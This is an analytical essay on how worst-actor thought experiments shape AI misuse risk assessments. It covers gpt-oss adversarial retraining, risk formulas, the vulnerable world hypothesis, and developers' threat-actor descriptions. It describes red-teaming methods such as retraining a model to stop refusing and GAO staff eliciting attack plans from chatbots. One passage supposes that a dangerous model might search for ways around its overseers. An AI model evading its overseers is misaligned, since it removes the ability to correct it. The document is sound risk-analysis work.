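# How worst-actor thought experiments shape and distort capability risk assessments

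## What the worst-actor question asks and what it leaves out

A worst-actor thought experiment asks what harm would follow if the most dangerous imaginable person or group had a given capability. People who assess dangerous technologies use it when a technology is new and has little record of misuse, because they can answer the question without waiting for an attack. Some companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the question about their own models before release, and the answers help them decide who may use a model and on what terms.

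OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked the worst-actor question in an unusually concrete form in 2025, while preparing to release gpt-oss. This large language model (LLM) has open weights, which means anyone can download the numbers that make up the model, retain a copy, retrain it, and run it where OpenAI can't monitor it or switch it off. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers played the attacker before the release. They imagined an adversary with technical expertise, strong computing infrastructure, the ability to gather specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. As that adversary would, they trained gpt-oss further until it almost never refused a request, and pushed its scores on tests of biology and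 hacking as high as they could, to find what they call "the ceiling for adversarial misuse".

The retrained model scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and OpenAI had already rated o3, an earlier model, below its "High" level of dangerous capability. The retrained model performed about as well as, or slightly better than, open-weight models that anyone could already download, and it fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Few developers seem to have copied the exercise. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported hostile retraining tests from before release.

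Most versions of the question are much less specific. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told an interviewer that he always worried about an "Osama Bin Laden" scenario in which "some truly evil person" turns part of modern life against innocent people, according to IBTimes UK's *AI in the Wrong Hands?*. Schmidt specified the person's motive but not their skill, their tool or the damage they would do. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the hacking capabilities of its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". This describes the dangerous actors only by their lack of that commitment.

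### Worst actor, worst outcome, most capable use

"Worst case" can mean the worst actor, the person or group with the strongest wish to do harm and the most skill at doing it. It can also mean the worst outcome, the largest harm that could follow. A third meaning is the most capable use of the model, which testers approach through elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. People easily shift from one meaning to another, partly because a good story about a villain tends to include all three.

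In practice, the most capable use of a model, the intent to cause harm and the largest harm do not always occur together. The people who got the most out of gpt-oss were OpenAI employees with no wish to hurt anyone. A very large harm need not be what anyone intended. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that works on catastrophic threats, gives the example of NotPetya, malicious software that spread by itself from network to network and caused disruption far beyond its original target. A tester who only types questions into a finished model learns little about its most capable use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats such standard tests as a lower bound on the worst case, and therefore calls for tests under hostile retraining before any open-weight release.

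The term "worst actor" is ambiguous, since the most skilled attacker and the one who gains most from a model may be different people. For cyberattacks, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced groups that use AI to work at larger scale. But a model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. The biology half of the gpt-oss exercise therefore assumed an attacker made up of an expert who retrains the model and a novice who benefits from it. Wallace and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that assembling some of the training data probably takes more expertise than a novice has, and they treat the result as an upper estimate of what a novice could gain.

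The exercise pushed elicitation close to its maximum, gave the actor a great deal of skill, and assumed malicious intent. The researchers measured test scores but did not translate them into deaths or dollars, so the exercise did not estimate the worst outcome. They say they did not aim to settle how risky the release was.

### From threat to expected harm

Risk analysts in national security have a standard way of taking such questions apart. *Converging Risks* sets it out as a product:

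Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors, intentions and capabilities that make harm possible. Vulnerability is the set of weaknesses that let a threat succeed, and consequence is the harm that results when it does. Keeping them separate helps explain cases like polio, where vaccination campaigns made populations far less vulnerable and the risk fell steeply, although the virus still exists.

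Threat is in turn the product of intent and capability. Capability is what a model or an actor is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. Intent is an actor's wish to cause a particular harm and willingness to act on it. Because the two are multiplied, the threat is close to zero when either factor is. A virologist at a public health laboratory may have a great deal of capability but no intent, while someone who posts fantasies of mass murder may have strong intent but no capability. The Federation of American Scientists warns against taking any of this as a literal equation, because attackers adapt to defences and the factors then change together.

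For an estimate with numbers in it, a finer division works better. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build their models of deliberate misuse from four factors:

Expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

The formula separates the number of actors from the number of attempts per actor because AI can affect either one, by leading more people to try or by letting each person try more often. An analyst applies the formula to one type of actor at a time and then adds up the results.

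Suppose a new model could help people break into payment systems, and that both expert groups intent on destruction and ordinary criminals might use it. All the numbers in this example are invented. Nobody knows how common the expert groups are, so the table lists them twice, assuming a different frequency each time.

| Type of actor | Actors | Attempts per actor per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected yearly harm |
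|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert groups, if rare | 0.01 | 1 | 50% | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Expert groups, if common | 10 | 2 | 50% | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Ordinary criminals | 200 | 5 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million |

(An entry of 0.01 actors means a one-in-a-hundred chance that such a group is active in a given year.)

An expert group that makes an attempt has an even chance of doing $1 billion of damage, so the expected harm per attempt is $500 million. That figure answers the worst-actor question, and it stays the same however many such groups there are. But the expected harm per year ranges from $5 million to $10 billion, a factor of two thousand, depending entirely on the number of actors and the number of attempts. Someone who asks what the worst actor could do estimates the chance of success and the harm per success but leaves out those two numbers.

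The worst-actor question also leaves out the ordinary criminals. If expert groups are rare, the criminals account for four times as much expected harm as the groups do, even though each criminal attempt has an expected cost of only $20,000. If expert groups are common, the criminals add little to the total. The $500 million figure doesn't help an analyst tell whether expert groups are rare or common.

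### Harm if, and harm to expect

The $500 million is a conditional risk: the expected harm if an assumption holds, in this case that a hostile expert group has the model and uses it. To get from there to the harm one should actually expect, an analyst has to multiply by the chance that the assumption comes true, and then add whatever harm comes about when it does not. Murray and colleagues cite a formula by another group, Wisakanto and colleagues, that shows where the gap lies:

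Chance of harmful scenario = chance the capability exists × chance someone misuses it, if it exists × chance harm occurs, if someone misuses it

A worst-actor thought experiment sets the first two terms to one. This is fine as long as everybody remembers it. The central error in this area is to forget, and to read "harm if a hostile expert has it" as "harm to expect". This is easy to do because both figures have the same units and people tend to drop the "if" when they copy a number into a summary.

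Aviation regulators work from the other end. As Murray and colleagues recount, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody at the agency needs a thought experiment to establish that such a failure would be terrible. The rule takes the severity for granted and limits the frequency. The safety policies of AI developers, Murray and colleagues complain, mostly set limits on what a model can do, and capability is only the source of a risk. (Their own method estimates all four factors, which brings difficulties of its own.)

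Conditional reasoning is still legitimate when it is labelled as conditional, because readers who reject an assumption can then see that the conclusion may not hold. In security work, a threat model describes who might attack, with what means, by what route and to what end. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales uses the term more broadly, for a systematic look at how AI might lead to catastrophe, and points out that anyone who builds such a model can either assess whether their claims about the future are plausible or assume the claims and work out what follows. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) takes the second approach and calls the result conditional. The paper lists its assumptions at the start, among them that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and it states that it will focus on how things go wrong and leave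 out AI's benefits.

Bales compares this with how NASA prepares a space mission. Its engineers explore failures plausible enough to deserve attention without first having to prove that any will happen. Similarly, a conditional model can show which safeguard would break, and what would break it, before anyone has a decent estimate of how often that will occur. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, supposes that a major attack has taken place and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have led to it. The paper presents its two scenarios as hypothetical and separates them from nine falsifiable predictions, which makes readers much less likely to mistake a vivid scenario for a forecast.

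### What the model adds

Some of the harm in any such estimate would happen without the new model. Uplift is how much better an actor does at a harmful task with a model than without it. Researchers can measure it by giving comparable people the same task with and without AI help. The improvement may be a higher success rate or time saved.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing tools and information allow. Analysts estimate it by subtracting a baseline, the risk with little or no use of AI, from the risk with the model. A developer about to add one more model to the many available may instead use those models as the baseline, as OpenAI did.

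In spring 2026, staff of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as malicious users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four systems produced attack plans that the agency judged feasible. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, adds that the information was not new, but that the systems pulled it together within hours instead of weeks or months. The uplift lay mostly in speed. How much risk that adds depends on whether those weeks of work would have stopped anyone. The test could not show this, because GAO's own staff supplied the intent and the persistence.

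In the payments example, suppose the expert groups would succeed 40% of the time without the model and 50% with it, while the ordinary criminals go from 0.5% to 2%. If expert groups are rare, the model adds $1 million a year through them and $15 million through the criminals. The most frightening actor was already good at the job and gains little. If expert groups are common, though, the same modest improvement adds $2 billion. (All this holds the number of actors and attempts fixed, which is generous to the model, given that Murray and colleagues expect AI to raise both.)

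A worst-actor answer can come close to settling a decision alone only when it is low. If the most capable attacker gains almost nothing from a model beyond what existing tools provide, the number of such attackers matters much less. OpenAI made roughly this argument for releasing gpt-oss. It is a good argument, but it has two weaknesses. The test can find only as much capability as the testers are skilled enough to draw out, and a test of how well a model performs a task does not capture the added risk from attackers who use it to make ten attempts instead of one. When the answer is high, the number of attackers and how often they would try matter a great deal, and the answer does not help the developer estimate either.

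## Why one dangerous person among many can dominate a risk

People who want to cause mass death are extremely rare, but the argument for the worst-actor question is that their rarity gives little protection once enough people hold a dangerous capability, because only one of them has to use it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies this argument to AI and supports it with historical examples in which one person could harm perhaps 5 people with a rock, 100 with a bomb a few hundred years ago, and 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945.

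That history shows how much harm one successful attack could cause, but not how many people could cause it. In 1945, nobody could build a nuclear weapon alone, and very few people could order the use of one. The argument works only if a capability is both very destructive and widely held, and the rarer dangerous people are, the more widely it has to be held.

### The chance that at least one person acts

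Suppose that N people have a capability and that each has a probability p of using it to do harm in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not is 1 − p. If the people act independently, the chance that none of them does is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. Therefore:

Chance that at least one acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, 10,000 people together pose a risk of about 1% a year, a million people pose a risk of 63%, and five million a risk of 99.3%. While N × p is well below one, the risk is very close to N × p, so doubling the number of people roughly doubles the risk. Once N × p is well above one, somebody is almost certain to act, and small changes to either number barely affect the risk.

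John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, built a model of how long civilizations last on this formula. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses two quantities. E is the number of entities (individuals, coalitions or states) that control a means of ending civilization, and P is the probability per year that any one of them triggers it. The chance that civilization survives y years is then (1 − P)^(E × y). Setting that chance to one half and solving for y gives the median wait:

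Median wait in years ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

With E at 10,000 and P at one in a million, the yearly chance of disaster is about 1% and the median wait is about 69 years. If P is a hundred times smaller, the median wait is about 6,900 years.

Sotos puts E, the number of people able to use the technology, at about two for nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For the median wait before either leader uses them to be at least 1,000 years, each leader's yearly probability of doing so has to stay below about 1 in 3,000. If 10,000 people held an equally destructive technology, each person's probability would have to be 5,000 times lower to keep the same median wait.

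Sotos counted the author names on scientific papers indexed under "genetic techniques" from 2008 to 2015 to get a rough idea of how large E might become. He found about 1.5 million names, almost 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms, and the count is best read as the pool from which capable people might come if some future technique made the rest of the work easy.

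The model makes the strong assumptions that the weapon never fails and that its first use ends civilization. An entity counts towards E only if it can both obtain the weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. P covers every reason for using the weapon, including folly and ineptitude, so some of the risk comes from people who aren't villains. The model also holds E and P constant, which is probably optimistic for E. If E grew by 1% a year, the 69-year wait would shrink to about 53 years.

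The 1% yearly chance of an attack depends heavily on the assumption that the 10,000 people act independently. If they all acted together or not at all, the chance would be one in a million. Real people are far less closely linked than that, but they do share laws, employers, colleagues and fashions in violence, which the formula leaves out.

A more basic objection is that E cannot stay above zero for centuries, because somebody will develop a defence. Sotos answers that attacks may come in a long series, each needing a different defence, and that a defence helps only if people can make it, distribute it and decide to use it before the attack takes hold. He admits that these replies are speculative. They show that inventing a defence isn't enough, but not that the series of attacks would be endless.

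### How little a clean record proves

The same formula shows that the absence of a civilization-ending event so far is only weak evidence that P is tiny. Suppose 10,000 people had held such a capability for 50 years without incident. The chance of seeing no event in those 500,000 actor-years is (1 − P)^500,000, which is only 5% if P is about 6 in a million. Statisticians therefore take 6 in a million as the upper limit on P, with 95% confidence. The "rule of three" approximates this limit as three divided by the number of actor-years.

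| Yearly probability per person (P) | Yearly chance with 10,000 people | Median wait | Chance of no event in 500,000 actor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 7 years | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 69 years | 61% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 6,900 years | 99.5% |

Half a century without an event is strong evidence against a P of 1 in 100,000, but it barely helps distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in 100 million, since both make such a record more likely than not. Lowering the upper limit on P to 1 in a million would take 300 years without an event, and lowering it to 1 in 100 million would take 30,000. Only years in which people had the capability count, so a new technology starts with almost no record.

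An analyst who cannot tell which of the two lower values is right might give them even odds. The yearly chance of disaster then averages 0.5%, and nearly all of that comes from the more frightening value. Even an analyst who gives the frightening value only one chance in a hundred gets twice the risk implied by the reassuring value alone. This is a good reason not to ignore a possibility just because it is unlikely. But the answer depends on the odds the analyst chose, and the record does little to show whether the right weight is one in two or one in a hundred.

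### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes an extreme version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful to some degree). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition".

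That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary widely. Some people or groups, called the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

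Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make one. Secrecy would eventually fail because others would make the same discovery, and nobody could remove all the glass and metal from the economy. Hundreds of people might each destroy a city without needing to coordinate, for reasons ranging from ideology and revenge to extortion and curiosity, even though no single person could destroy civilization.

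The more harm each use of a technology does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If a small nuclear device took five semi-skilled people a year to build, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend a year making a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release, he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years.

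He considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a part of the residual that no punishment would deter, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. With easy nukes, the conclusion holds even if this guess is ten times too high, since 800 people could still destroy hundreds of cities. But among 10,000 specialists, the same fraction gives an expected number of only 0.01. A worst-actor argument about a particular technology therefore depends heavily on who can really use it, because the same guess makes disaster nearly certain if everyone has the capability but unlikely if only specialists do.

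Ćirković, an astronomer who replied to Bostrom, proposes reducing the risk by mapping in advance where the dangerous technologies lie and by shrinking the residual through deradicalization. Bostrom expects little from deradicalization. He estimates that halving the residual would cut this kind of risk by perhaps 5 or 10%, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many willing people a future technology would require. Halving their number matters only if the requirement falls between the old number and the new one. A factor of two is about a third of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders, halving changes the outcome in roughly 5 to 10% of cases.

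This reasoning is sound for a technology that anyone can use. But when only a small group can act and N × p is far below one, halving p halves the risk, so deradicalization looks much more useful. Bostrom makes this kind of exception for a technology that only certain laboratories can use at first, where screening staff more closely could make a real difference for some years.

Bostrom concludes that protection in the general case would require policing able to stop almost anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. His example is a world where everybody wears a tag that continuously uploads video and sound. He does not endorse such a system outright, grants that it could make oppression more likely, and treats his argument as one consideration among several. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily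 more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

We don't know whether a black ball exists. Bostrom acknowledges this, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there isn't one. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes an alternative, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which no such technology is likely to turn up even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is. Nielsen, a physicist, believed something like this for most of his life but now has doubts. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. The anecdote is a fair warning against dismissing a danger because it sounds absurd, though it isn't evidence that any particular absurd-sounding danger is real.

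### When a tool widens the skilled population

Dangerous technologies usually spread gradually beyond a handful of specialists, as falling cost or difficulty puts them within reach of more people. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives a rough estimate of how fast this can happen by counting the people and families rich enough to pay for the scientists and equipment behind an engineered plague. About two dozen could afford it at $50 billion, 228 at $10 billion, and 2,755 at $1 billion. A 50-fold drop in price therefore increases the number of possible buyers more than a hundredfold.

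When more people gain a dangerous skill, the added danger depends on how skill and intent are correlated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a million people, of whom 1,000 have a dangerous skill and 100 want to cause mass harm. A new tool then gives the skill to 9,000 more people, who are as likely to be hostile as anyone else who lacked it.

| How skill and intent go together | Expected skilled and hostile people before the tool | After the tool | Increase |
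|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people are a tenth as likely as average to be hostile | 0.01 | 0.91 | 91 times |
| Skill and intent are unrelated | 0.1 | 1 | 10 times |
| Skilled people are 100 times as likely as average to be hostile | 10 | 10.8 | 1.08 times |

Long training may tend to filter out hostile people, or to give them too much to lose. If so, a tool that replaces the training removes this unplanned protection, and the danger grows much faster than the number of skilled people. If hostile people already go out of their way to acquire the skill, the tool adds little to an already large danger. The worst-actor question assumes one person with both skill and intent, so its answer is the same in both cases.

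Sotos mentions an extreme version of the last row, in which someone learns the technology specifically to end civilization. That person's P is one, and in the model the expected survival time drops to zero as soon as they have learned it. A few groups have behaved somewhat like this. Bostrom cites the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons, though that doesn't show how close they came to getting them.

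The table also assumes that the 9,000 newcomers are a random sample. People choose whether to use a tool on the open market, so its users are not a random sample. If the other hostile people lacked only skill, and the tool supplies it to anyone who asks, nearly all 100 could end up both hostile and skilled. This possibility is why help for novices is such a concern in AI, but it depends on skill being the only thing missing. Someone who also lacks money, patience, materials or accomplices remains incapable even with the tool, and so still does not count towards E under Sotos's definition.

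### Being searched against

So far p has described a population, and the question has been how common dangerous people are in it. Some dangers are different because someone is actively looking for the weak point. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, separates these cases in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), which he wrote after noticing that he had confused two of them.

The most important reason Shlegeris gives for assuming the worst is that something is optimizing against you. If a safeguard has a thousand possible ways past it and only one works, a user who tries one at random gets through 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who can keep trying eventually gets through. When someone objects that a particular attack is far-fetched, he answers that the adversary is selecting for exactly such attacks. The objector has to show that nobody is searching, or that the weakness doesn't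 exist or is too hard to find.

He contrasts this with a process, such as training an AI model, that merely picks from a range of outcomes, some of them bad. Training does not select for dangerous models, so the risk depends on how common they are among the models it might produce. If half of those are safe, there is an even chance of getting a safe one. But if a dangerous model emerges, it may search for ways around its overseers, and then blocking some of its options achieves little.

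The risk of misuse depends on how often hostile experts appear and on what they do once they are at work. Worst-case reasoning can't be used to estimate the first. A worst-actor thought experiment is well justified for the second, because it is sensible to assume that a hostile expert will find any weakness that can be found and will move to another target if the first is too well defended.

Nielsen makes the related point that a simple recipe for disaster could exist without anyone having stumbled on it, because chance explores very little of what is possible. For instance, there are so many ways to arrange water molecules that billions of years of natural history have covered almost none of them. Dangerous weapons have generally come from better understanding, which lets people direct their search instead of searching at random.

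Shlegeris's other reasons are more about what to work on than what will happen. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although they know this is usually false, because a system that is secure under that assumption is also secure under milder ones. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may still work on the bad scenarios because effort makes the most difference there. Improbable failures can also add up. If a hundred independent failures each have a 1% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 63%, by the same formula that applies to people.

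Removing half of the weaknesses removes about half of the risk from a random process, but it may remove almost none of the risk from a patient attacker who needs only one weakness. A critical reader of *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* complained that it lists replies to an objection without showing any deep difference between the arguments. Given this distinction, the complaint seems too harsh for the first two reasons.

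### What the question has turned up

A question that gives poor estimates of risk might still be a good way to find risks that nobody had noticed. The best-known argument for this comes from the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to WNYC Studios, the official commission that investigated them partly blamed "a failure of the imagination", because officials had not seriously considered that terrorists might fly hijacked airliners into buildings. Tom Clancy had imagined something close to this in his 1994 thriller *Debt of Honor*, in which a pilot crashes a commercial jumbo jet into the US Capitol (ASIS International, *The Future of Threat Predictions*, 2008). The Department of Homeland Security later invited science fiction writers to help it think of threats, an early and less formal version of the exercises that intelligence analysts use.

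The security writer Bruce Schneier called the exercise embarrassing. In *Imagining Threats*, Schneier (2009) blames the attacks on failures of central coordination and local control within the FBI, along with some lucky breaks for the attackers, rather than on a failure of imagination. He argues that more imagination mostly produces "movie-plot threats", which raise fear and lead people to overestimate the risk.

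Clancy's novel partly supports both sides. It shows that someone trying to imagine a terrible attack could hit on roughly the right method seven years early. But Clancy's attacker was a vengeful Japanese pilot, and nothing in the book would have helped an agency tell this plot from hundreds of other frightening ones or find the men preparing the real attack. Imagining the method could have led crews and airports, for example, to prepare for it, but finding the attackers required the kind of investigative work that Schneier says failed.

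In 2020 the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina drug company, to speak about how someone might misuse its technology. The company used AI to design candidate medicines, and its software normally avoided toxic molecules. Fabio Urbina, one of its scientists, told Chemistry World that within five minutes of discussion he and his colleagues realized they could make it favor toxic molecules instead. They left it running overnight. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidate molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Some were known chemical weapons, and the software rated many of the new ones as more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. The researchers published the result in 2022 and did not make any of the molecules.

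This is impressive as a discovery, and it took almost no resources. People who worked with these tools every day had missed a danger that became obvious as soon as someone asked what a hostile user would do. Shahar Avin, a risk researcher at Cambridge, told Chemistry World that he was less surprised by the finding than by how much it shocked the field, since the test should have been a natural one to run.

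It is much less clear how dangerous the discovery was. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, replied in Scientific American that past programmes have shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. To turn a list of candidates into a weapon, someone still has to work out which predictions are right, make the substance and deliver it. Urbina himself expected a number of false positives. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, says the experiment demonstrated how easily someone could redirect the software but did not test the toxicity of the new molecules.

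Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins, countered in the same article that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the making of a weapon. That would be true if finding candidates were the slow step, but the chemist Jeffrey Kovac doubted that it was. He told Chemistry World that good chemists have long been able to design new molecules and that existing chemical weapons are already very toxic. A list of 40,000 candidates would do little for attackers who can already make and deliver one of those weapons, since they have little need for a worse one, and it would do little for attackers who can't.

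## How AI developers turn an imagined attacker into a test

The scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals asked what a hostile user would do with their software because a conference invited them to. The largest AI developers now ask this before major releases, and they have written down in advance how they will respond in documents called frontier safety policies. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the policies as nested if-then commitments and traces them to an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research nonprofit METR, compares twelve of them and lists other common elements, including protecting a model's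 weights from theft and limiting how the developer deploys it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes each step from imagining an attacker to making a decision. It starts with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company then looks for harms that a particular kind of attacker could cause with advanced AI but could not have caused, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.

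OpenAI sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry, each based on a different attacker. The High level, which triggers the first safeguards, is based on the less frightening one, a novice who gets help with known threats. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. A model reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without people once someone connects it to the right equipment.

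OpenAI then runs automated evaluations, having chosen in advance what score on each would be a warning sign. It may follow them with slower work, such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software they have. If the company plans to release the weights, they also retrain the model.

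An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Before releasing a model at the High level, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards are good enough. It can argue that malicious users won't be able to get dangerous help from the model, that its monitors will stop them before they do too much harm, or that the people with access won't misuse it. Only the last argument concerns intent, which OpenAI takes for granted until then. Neither biology threshold includes a number of attackers or attempts.

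Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the frequency of misuse to the end of the assessment. A model that reaches none of Google's capability levels counts as an acceptable risk. If a model reaches one of the misuse levels, the company weighs how well its safeguards work, what other public models already offer, and how frequent and serious related incidents have been. This order is sensible because a finding of low capability can nearly settle the matter without any estimate of frequency. But it postpones the hardest estimate, how many people would attempt misuse, until the company has a model it wants to release.

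### The attackers in twelve policies

The later steps all depend on who the attacker is assumed to be. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in twelve developers' policies, as of 21 April 2026, for misuse involving hacking or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Eight developers describe an attacker for at least one of these, and four describe none.

| Developer | CBRN weapons | Hacking |
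|---|---|---|
| Magic | A malicious non-expert, or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | Someone with, for example, an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| G42 | Someone with introductory biology experience | "Even a determined actor" |
| Microsoft | People with a science or technical education; experts with PhDs | "Low-skilled" actors; "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
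| Google | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| Meta | Actors of low, moderate and high skill; "a group with extensive resources" | Only a comparison with the time that teams of human experts would need |
| OpenAI | "Novice" actors; experts; "terrorists" | "Unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background; expert-backed teams | None |
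| Cohere, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | None | None |

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, gives the most usable description in the table. Its policy concerns a malicious undergraduate who, with those three months and that money, would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Two teams using this description independently would design roughly similar tests, and an outsider could object if the testers had spent only a week and $10,000.

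The word "terrorists" is too broad to define a test. Zhang puts the cost of the 2010 stabbing of a British member of parliament at about $75 at most, and the cost of Aum Shinrikyo's nerve agent programme at roughly $69 million in 2026 dollars, about 900,000 times as much. "Well-resourced" is also too vague, since a developer can decide after the test how many resources it had in mind. Zhang points out that several companies say they want realistic tests, but that nobody can check whether a test is realistic when the policy doesn't specify whom it should represent.

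A precise description can still be wrong. Magic's policy gives no evidence that such undergraduates exist, and people can disagree about what counts as "a substantial chance." Magic wrote the policy in July 2024 with a budget fixed in dollars, which describes a stronger attacker each year as computing gets cheaper. But because the description is precise, people can see these problems and debate them.

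Some of the policies have already changed. Zhang quotes a version of Anthropic's policy that mentions "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July describes a "well-resourced team" in more detail, for example as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. A model meets the threshold if such a team could use it to create and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, whom the team would have needed if the best AI models available were those of 2023. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends protection against attackers among a developer's own staff, including its chief executive.

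Google's version of April 2026 adds lower "tracked" levels, including one for CBRN weapons, to catch harms that are significant but not severe. This gives the company a reason to act on a model that isn't yet useful for the worst outcome. Meta also published a new version that month. According to Zhang, Meta wants its tests to model "competent, incentivized adversaries" and to consider their money and their access to computing, restricted materials and laboratories. These are the right things to specify, but a tester would also need to know what separates medium skill from low skill in such policies, a question Zhang raises.

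OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, is the oldest of these four companies' policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August, after a model called Astra came close to the Critical level for hacking.

Which attacker a developer imagines also affects how closely it guards its model's weights. In the previous version of its safety framework, from September 2025, Google reasoned that the people who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons were unlikely to be able to steal the model as a cybercrime syndicate might. That is probably true, but the reasoning assumes that the thief and the weapon maker are the same person. A syndicate could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and people without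 the skills to steal the model could then use it to help them make a weapon.

Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to describe attackers in advance, because they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. But Zhang finds that major open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, largely haven't published such descriptions.

### Five attempts or a hundred

An attacker who fails can often try again, so testers have to decide how many attempts to allow. Zhang asks whether one success in 5 attempts or one in 100 better reflects the time and money an attacker has. If a model completes a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The same formula gives the chance that at least one dangerous person acts, with k as the number of people instead of attempts.

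| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 10% | 41% | Over 99.9% |

Suppose a developer's warning level is a 50% chance that an attacker succeeds at least once. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts is far below that level if the developer assumes the attacker gets five attempts, but the same model is above it if the developer assumes a hundred.

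In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues tested hacking ability on puzzles from security competitions. They fitted a curve to the results and estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level puzzles would take 367 attempts per puzzle. They think this many attempts could be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working in private, such as one searching open-source code for flaws. An attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system would probably be deterred, because each failed attempt risks detection.

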